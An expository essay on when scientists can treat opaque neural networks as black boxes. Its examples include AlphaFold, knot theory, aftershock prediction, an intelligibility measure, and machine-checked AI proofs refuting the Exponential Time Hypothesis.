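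Looking inside a trained network does not always reveal which algorithm it uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical tasks and listed every candidate explanation that met the usual standards of interpretability research. They found that different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, a single part could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same internal activity. They suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the one we have lets us predict and control the network. A scientist doesn't need to choose between two explanations if both give the same answer to every question she has about the network.

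### When the algorithm matters

A neural network that adds numbers modulo 59 is fully an implementation black box for someone who only wants the sums. She can state the function and check the network's answers for all 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of inputs. If they are all correct, it makes no difference to her whether the network uses the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or another one.

An engineer who plans to alter the network needs to know more about how it works. If it uses a single pizza circle, a little noise can swamp the weak signal from nearly opposite numbers, although the clock method would cope with the same noise. Networks that give identical answers by different algorithms may also differ in which new tasks they learn quickly. A mathematician looking for a new way of adding cares only about the algorithm.

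Most scientific networks compute functions that nobody can state, but some come close to the arithmetic case. Climate modellers have trained networks to imitate the part of a simulation that handles convection, the rising and sinking of air, then replaced that part with the networks. The original code serves as a specification. A modeller who doubts the network's answer can run the original code on the same input and compare the results. If they agree closely enough across the conditions that will arise in her simulation, she can leave the network's weights unexamined. Whether the original code describes real convection is a separate question, which she would have faced without the network.

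A doctor with a network trained on hospital records has no such code to run. The test results may be all she needs for patients like those in the test. For a patient with a combination of illnesses that the test didn't cover, she also needs to know things like whether the network treats asthma as a sign of lower risk, though she still doesn't need to know every weight. That information may be hidden in weights she could ignore for her other patients.

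## Accepting the tool as opaque and judging its output

A doctor whose hospital uses a neural network with no specification could judge it only by its output. Kaiser and colleagues describe three ways in which scientists have responded to AI that predicts accurately but is opaque. Some accept the predictions as they are. Others try to identify and test the links between inputs and outputs, either by designing a network that is easier to interpret or by analysing a finished one with tools such as saliency maps. The newest response is to leave the AI opaque but have it produce a mathematical theory instead of predictions, then judge the theory as if a person had proposed it.

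### What AlphaFold's predictions settle

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2 predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids. Kaiser and colleagues call this kind of use "fact finding", and they repeat a comparison between AI and a microscope, which reveals things that scientists could not otherwise see but does not explain them. But they consider a network's facts less secure than what a microscope shows, because those facts are statistical associations that partly reflect the assumptions of the learning method.

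A biologist who needs the shape of one protein may not mind that the network predicting it is opaque. She can check the prediction by measuring the shape with X-rays, as scientists checked each asteroid trail, or rely on the network's past accuracy on similar proteins.

The predictions don't show how the chain reaches its shape. Kaiser and colleagues quote the chemist Alan Fersht, who calls the folding pathway "a different type of challenge" from the structure. Two proteins could reach the same shape in different ways. One might first form short coils that then pack together, while the other collapses into a loose ball and forms its detailed structure later. If a network correctly predicts the final shape of both, we still can't tell from its output which protein folded which way.

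Understanding how AlphaFold 2 computes a protein's final shape might not show how the protein folds, because the network could reach that shape by calculations unrelated to the order in which a real chain folds. Someone who studies folding would need evidence about partly folded chains even if she understood every weight in the network.

Users can also test, without looking inside the network, whether a structure predictor's output depends on physical forces or on resemblances between proteins. Many proteins have a pocket, called a binding site, where a smaller molecule attaches because the surrounding amino acids attract it. With a predictor that places small molecules as well as folding the protein, a chemist can change the protein's sequence so that the amino acids around the pocket no longer attract the molecule, or so that they fill the pocket completely. If the predictor still puts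 the molecule there, it is probably relying on resemblance to proteins in its training data. That would matter little to someone studying close relatives of well-known proteins, but a great deal to someone designing new binding sites.

### Discovery and justification

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) explains when scientists can ignore a network's opacity. It uses an old philosophical distinction between how scientists come to consider an idea (the context of discovery) and how they show that it is right (the context of justification). Duede argues that opacity causes trouble mainly when scientists treat a network's output as a finding in its own right, and gives protein structure prediction as an example. If the network only leads them to an idea that they then justify by other means, its opacity doesn't weaken the justification.

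Duede's first case comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. A knot has geometric properties, such as the volume of the space around it, and algebraic ones, such as its signature, a whole number that carries information about how the loop is tangled. Mathematicians had imagined that the two kinds of property might be connected but had no evidence. In 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric properties. Its predictions were correct about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the two kinds of property were probably connected.

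The researchers then measured how strongly each geometric property affected the network's error. Three numbers stood out, and the mathematicians combined them into a new quantity that they called the slope. They guessed a formula relating the slope to the signature, found knots that broke it, and revised it into a theorem:

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × vol × inj⁻³

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume, c is a fixed number, and inj is a length that is small when the space around the knot has a very narrow part. For example, if a knot's slope is 8.3, its signature should be about 4, within a margin that grows with the volume and becomes eight times larger when inj halves.

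The mathematicians proved this theorem without referring to the network, so the proof would be just as good if the network had been right by luck. They did check which inputs mattered, but Duede argues that this didn't require looking inside the network, because the inputs were never hidden and the researchers could have found the important ones by trying different combinations.

Judging a tool by its output protects scientists from false leads better than from missed ones. If a network suggests a connection that isn't there, the attempt to prove it will fail. But if the network does no better than guessing, mathematicians may abandon a true idea, and no later step will correct the mistake. Before giving up, they need to know whether the network failed because there is no connection or because its design or training was unsuitable.

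In the second case, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. On the ranking measure where guessing scores 50%, the network scored 85% and the best existing theory about 58%. The researchers compared the network's forecasts with maps of known physical quantities and found that three of them explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Geophysicists had not thought these three quantities relevant, and the network's inputs and outputs did not include them.

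Duede argues that a revised theory using these quantities can be justified without relying on the network, because it fits basic physics and predicts aftershocks better than the old theory. This is right as long as scientists test the predictions against real aftershocks. A formula that closely matches the network's forecasts will probably match its mistakes too, so agreement with the network isn't a separate test.

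### Scoring a theory by its constants

The aftershock researchers had to extract the physics themselves. Under the third response, the machine would extract it and produce a theory. Kaiser and colleagues point out that the machine wouldn't need to disclose how it represents concepts internally, just as physicists don't have to submit brain measurements with their papers. But people must be able to understand the theory. Kaiser and colleagues start from the philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion that a theory is intelligible if scientists can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Newton's law of gravitation easily meets this criterion, since anyone who knows it can see that doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the force to a quarter.

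For mathematical theories, they propose a measure of intelligibility:

I = 1 − N_E/N_O

N_O is the number of variables that stand for something in the world, and N_E is the number of constants that scientists have to measure or fit to data. A theory with no such constants gets the highest possible score, which is 1.

| Statement | Variables | Constants | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's second law, F = ma | Force, mass, acceleration | None | 1 |
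| Newton's law of gravitation, F = GMm/r² | Force, two masses, distance | G | 3/4 |
| Mass–energy equivalence, E = mc² | Energy, mass | c | 1/2 |
| Network with N_h hidden layers | Input, output | 2(N_h + 1) | −N_h |

The gravitation law has four variables and one constant, so its score is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. In a simple network, each hidden layer and the output layer have one array of weights and one of biases (numbers added to the weighted sums). Kaiser and colleagues count each array as one constant, so a network with N_h hidden layers has 2(N_h + 1) constants. With two variables, its score is 1 − 2(N_h + 1)/2 = −N_h, so a network with 100 hidden layers scores −100.

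The paper's counts for AlphaFold 2 are inconsistent. A figure caption lists about 2,000 hidden layers and 4,000 constants, for a score of about −2,000, while a table lists about 2,000 constants, which would make the score −999. The difference hardly matters, because both scores are far below those of any theory in the table. Kaiser and colleagues describe the measure as approximate and treat a difference between two scores as significant only if it remains after adding or subtracting one from the counts.

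The rule for counting constants is a bigger problem, because a whole array counts as one constant, however many numbers it contains. The digit-recognition network with 100 hidden nodes has 79,510 adjustable numbers, but they belong to four arrays, so it scores −1. Kaiser and colleagues consider networks that score between −1 and 1 highly intelligible. If each adjustable number counted separately, the same network would score −39,754. Under the actual rule, it would still score −1 if its hidden layer had a million nodes.

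Adding variables can also raise the score. Suppose a network with one hidden layer predicts one disease from the 41,072 kinds of medical entry that Deep Patient used. If each kind counts as a variable because it stands for a different drug, test or diagnosis, the score is 1 − 4/41,073, or about 0.9999. That is higher than the score for Newton's law of gravitation, but no doctor could say what the network would predict if a patient stopped taking one drug. The network would fail de Regt's criterion, which the measure is supposed to make precise. Kaiser and colleagues warn against adding variables unnecessarily, but mainly because irrelevant ones make training harder.

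The measure works better for comparing short formulas, where each constant is a single number. A program that searches for physical laws could use it to avoid formulas that fit the data only because they have many adjustable constants. The measure doesn't show whether a scientist could reason with the resulting formula.

### A proof that no person wrote

Kaiser and colleagues list three abilities that a machine would need to produce a revolutionary theory: proving mathematical statements, working with scientific concepts, and combining the two into statements that measurements can test. AI models have since clearly shown the first ability. In the knot case, the network supplied a hint and people proved the result. In October 2026, models at Anthropic and OpenAI supplied both the hint and the proof when they refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

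The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether any setting of n switches meets every condition on a list. A typical condition is "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 switches. Better methods existed, and *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* lists the record in August 2026 as about 1.307ⁿ steps, or roughly 400 billion for 100 switches. But 1.307ⁿ equals 2^(0.386n), so the exponent still grew in proportion to n.

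Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi hypothesized in 1999 that, for some number c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Refuting the hypothesis would require an algorithm whose exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c, however small.

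Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents such an algorithm. An internal Claude model found its core on 16 October, producing 14 million tokens of text with no human input. OpenAI's model found one on the same day. Leaving out a much smaller factor, the running time in both papers is

2^(C × n × log log n/√(log n))

for some constant C. The fraction log log n/√(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, though very slowly. OpenAI also produced a machine-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound, in which log log n is squared. With logarithms to base 2, the two fractions are:

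| Number of switches | Fraction in the papers | Fraction in OpenAI's machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2^65,536 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 2^1,048,576 | 0.0195 | 0.39 |
| 2^1,073,741,824 | 0.0009 | 0.027 |

Both fractions eventually become smaller than any fixed c/C, so either bound is enough to refute the hypothesis.

### Why the search can stay hidden

Suppose someone claims that 8,051 isn't a prime number and offers 83 × 97 as evidence. You can confirm the claim by multiplying the two numbers, which is much easier than finding them, and you don't need to know whether the person found them by an ingenious method or by luck.

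A formal proof allows the same kind of check for theorems that nobody could confirm with one multiplication. Its author writes every step in a precise language, and each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check them one at a time. Both companies used Lean, in which a small program called the kernel makes the final check. Errors in the other parts of Lean, which help people and AI models write proofs, don't endanger the theorem, because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow.

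A mathematician who wants to know whether the hypothesis is false can therefore leave the model's 14 million tokens unread. The model is an implementation black box for her question. It is much safer than a network that predicts diseases, because a checked proof covers every value of n, while a test on 3,000 patients supports conclusions only about similar patients. The model also need not be right most of the time, since one valid proof is enough.

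By contrast, a researcher who wants to build a better theorem-proving model needs to know how the existing one searched, which the finished proof doesn't show.

### What people still have to trust

The kernel checks that a proof leads to the theorem as written in Lean, but it can't check that this is the theorem the mathematicians meant. If the Lean file defined time so that an algorithm could do unlimited work in one step, it would be easy to prove that 3-SAT has a fast algorithm, and the result would be worthless. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns of this limit in its documentation and kept the file containing the statement short so that a reader could check it. The reader then has to read only the definitions and the theorem, not the whole proof.

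AI models wrote Anthropic's Lean proof, and other copies of the same models reviewed it and compared it with the paper. Their review is weaker evidence than the kernel's check, because copies of the same model may make the same mistakes.

Szeider made this check in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, soon after OpenAI announced its proof, and confirmed that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound than the one OpenAI printed. A mathematician who cares only about the hypothesis can ignore the difference, but one who wants to cite the exact running time can't rely on the Lean check.

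A subtler gap was that, according to Novaknown, both Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers gave running times for a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, who was independently replicating the proofs with tools written by Claude, noticed that the step from one to the other was informal. By 6 November, Toledo had reported machine checks that close the gap for both companies' proofs, though some connecting steps are still in ordinary prose. Toledo also notes that whether Lean's version of the hypothesis matches the textbook version is still a matter of interpretation and has not been proved.

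People also have to trust Lean's basic axioms, its kernel, and the computer that runs the kernel. But thousands of proofs depend on the same kernel, so a fault in it has many chances to show up, and a mathematician can also run the proof through a second checker that other people wrote.

Human proofs also require trust, often with less to support it. Novaknown reports that László Babai's fast algorithm for deciding whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error, which Babai then repaired. Fortnow admits in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that he gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs and relies on their authors and other readers.

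### Shorter proofs and the need to understand

Lean can check an unreadable proof as easily as a clear one. The journal *Science*, which Novaknown cites, described OpenAI's first version as "completely unreadable", and a team spent ten days rewriting it. Mathematicians do this work because they want to know more than whether a theorem is true.

As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours checking every step of a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, but when Fortnow's supervisor, Michael Sipser, asked for the intuition, Fortnow "had nothing". Real understanding came years later, when Fortnow and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of the same result. Beisbart's imaginary scientist Susan is in much the same position with her fully checked simulation.

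Within two days of the announcements, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler refutations of the hypothesis, which Fortnow notes aimed for simplicity instead of the best running time. Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a later, self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that is 18 pages long. Mazor and Pass say that the main ideas are theirs, but they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore possible constructions and formalize their sketches. Calling the proof purely human would therefore be misleading, but it gives people an argument they can follow, which the machine check alone did not.

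How much of the proof a person needs to know depends on how she will use the result. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume the hypothesis or a stronger one. Someone who has proved "if the hypothesis is true, then problem X is hard" needs to know only that the hypothesis is false. Her theorem remains correct but no longer gives a reason to think X is hard. As Fortnow points out, X could still be hard for some other reason.

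A reader can also tell from the theorem's statement alone that the new algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through n cities. Fortnow explains that translating the problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. If n cities became n² variables, for instance, the exponent in the running time would be n² times a slowly shrinking fraction. This would eventually be far larger than n, roughly the exponent in the best existing method.

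An engineer who wants to run the algorithm has to look inside the proof. The theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, and because of its constant C, it doesn't show where the benefit begins. Szeider worked out that point from the choices made in OpenAI's paper. Even the faster version tries every possibility unless the numbers of variables and clauses reach about 2^131,071, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store a problem that large, so the engineer should keep her old software, even though the result changes what theorists believe about computation.

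### Why a theory of nature needs more

For a machine-made physical theory, Kaiser and colleagues recommend something close to the same approach of ignoring its origin and checking the product. But they keep intelligibility and empirical validity separate, and a proof checker can't establish empirical validity.

Suppose a machine proposes that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance, F = GMm/r³, instead of the square. This law also has four variables and one constant, so it too scores 3/4. Its consequences are just as easy to work out, and Lean could verify them. For circular orbits, Newton's law makes a planet's year proportional to r^1.5, while the cubic law makes it proportional to r². Mars is about 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last about 1.88 Earth years under Newton's law and 2.32 under the cubic one. Both calculations are correct, so we can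 tell which law to reject only by observing Mars, whose year lasts 1.88 Earth years.

A valid proof also settles its theorem for good, whereas observations can support a scientific theory or show that it is false, but never prove it true. This is because theories assume, as Kaiser and colleagues explain, that nature will behave tomorrow, and elsewhere, as it has here today, and no experiment can establish this in general. The evidence may also take a long time to arrive. General relativity predicted gravitational waves nearly a century before anyone detected them.

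The two kinds of check can work together, as they did in the nineteenth century for Augustin Fresnel's theory that light is a wave. Siméon Poisson showed that if Fresnel was right, there should be a bright spot in the centre of the shadow of a round disk. Poisson thought this was absurd and meant it as an objection. A proof checker could have confirmed his deduction, but not whether the spot existed. François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot.
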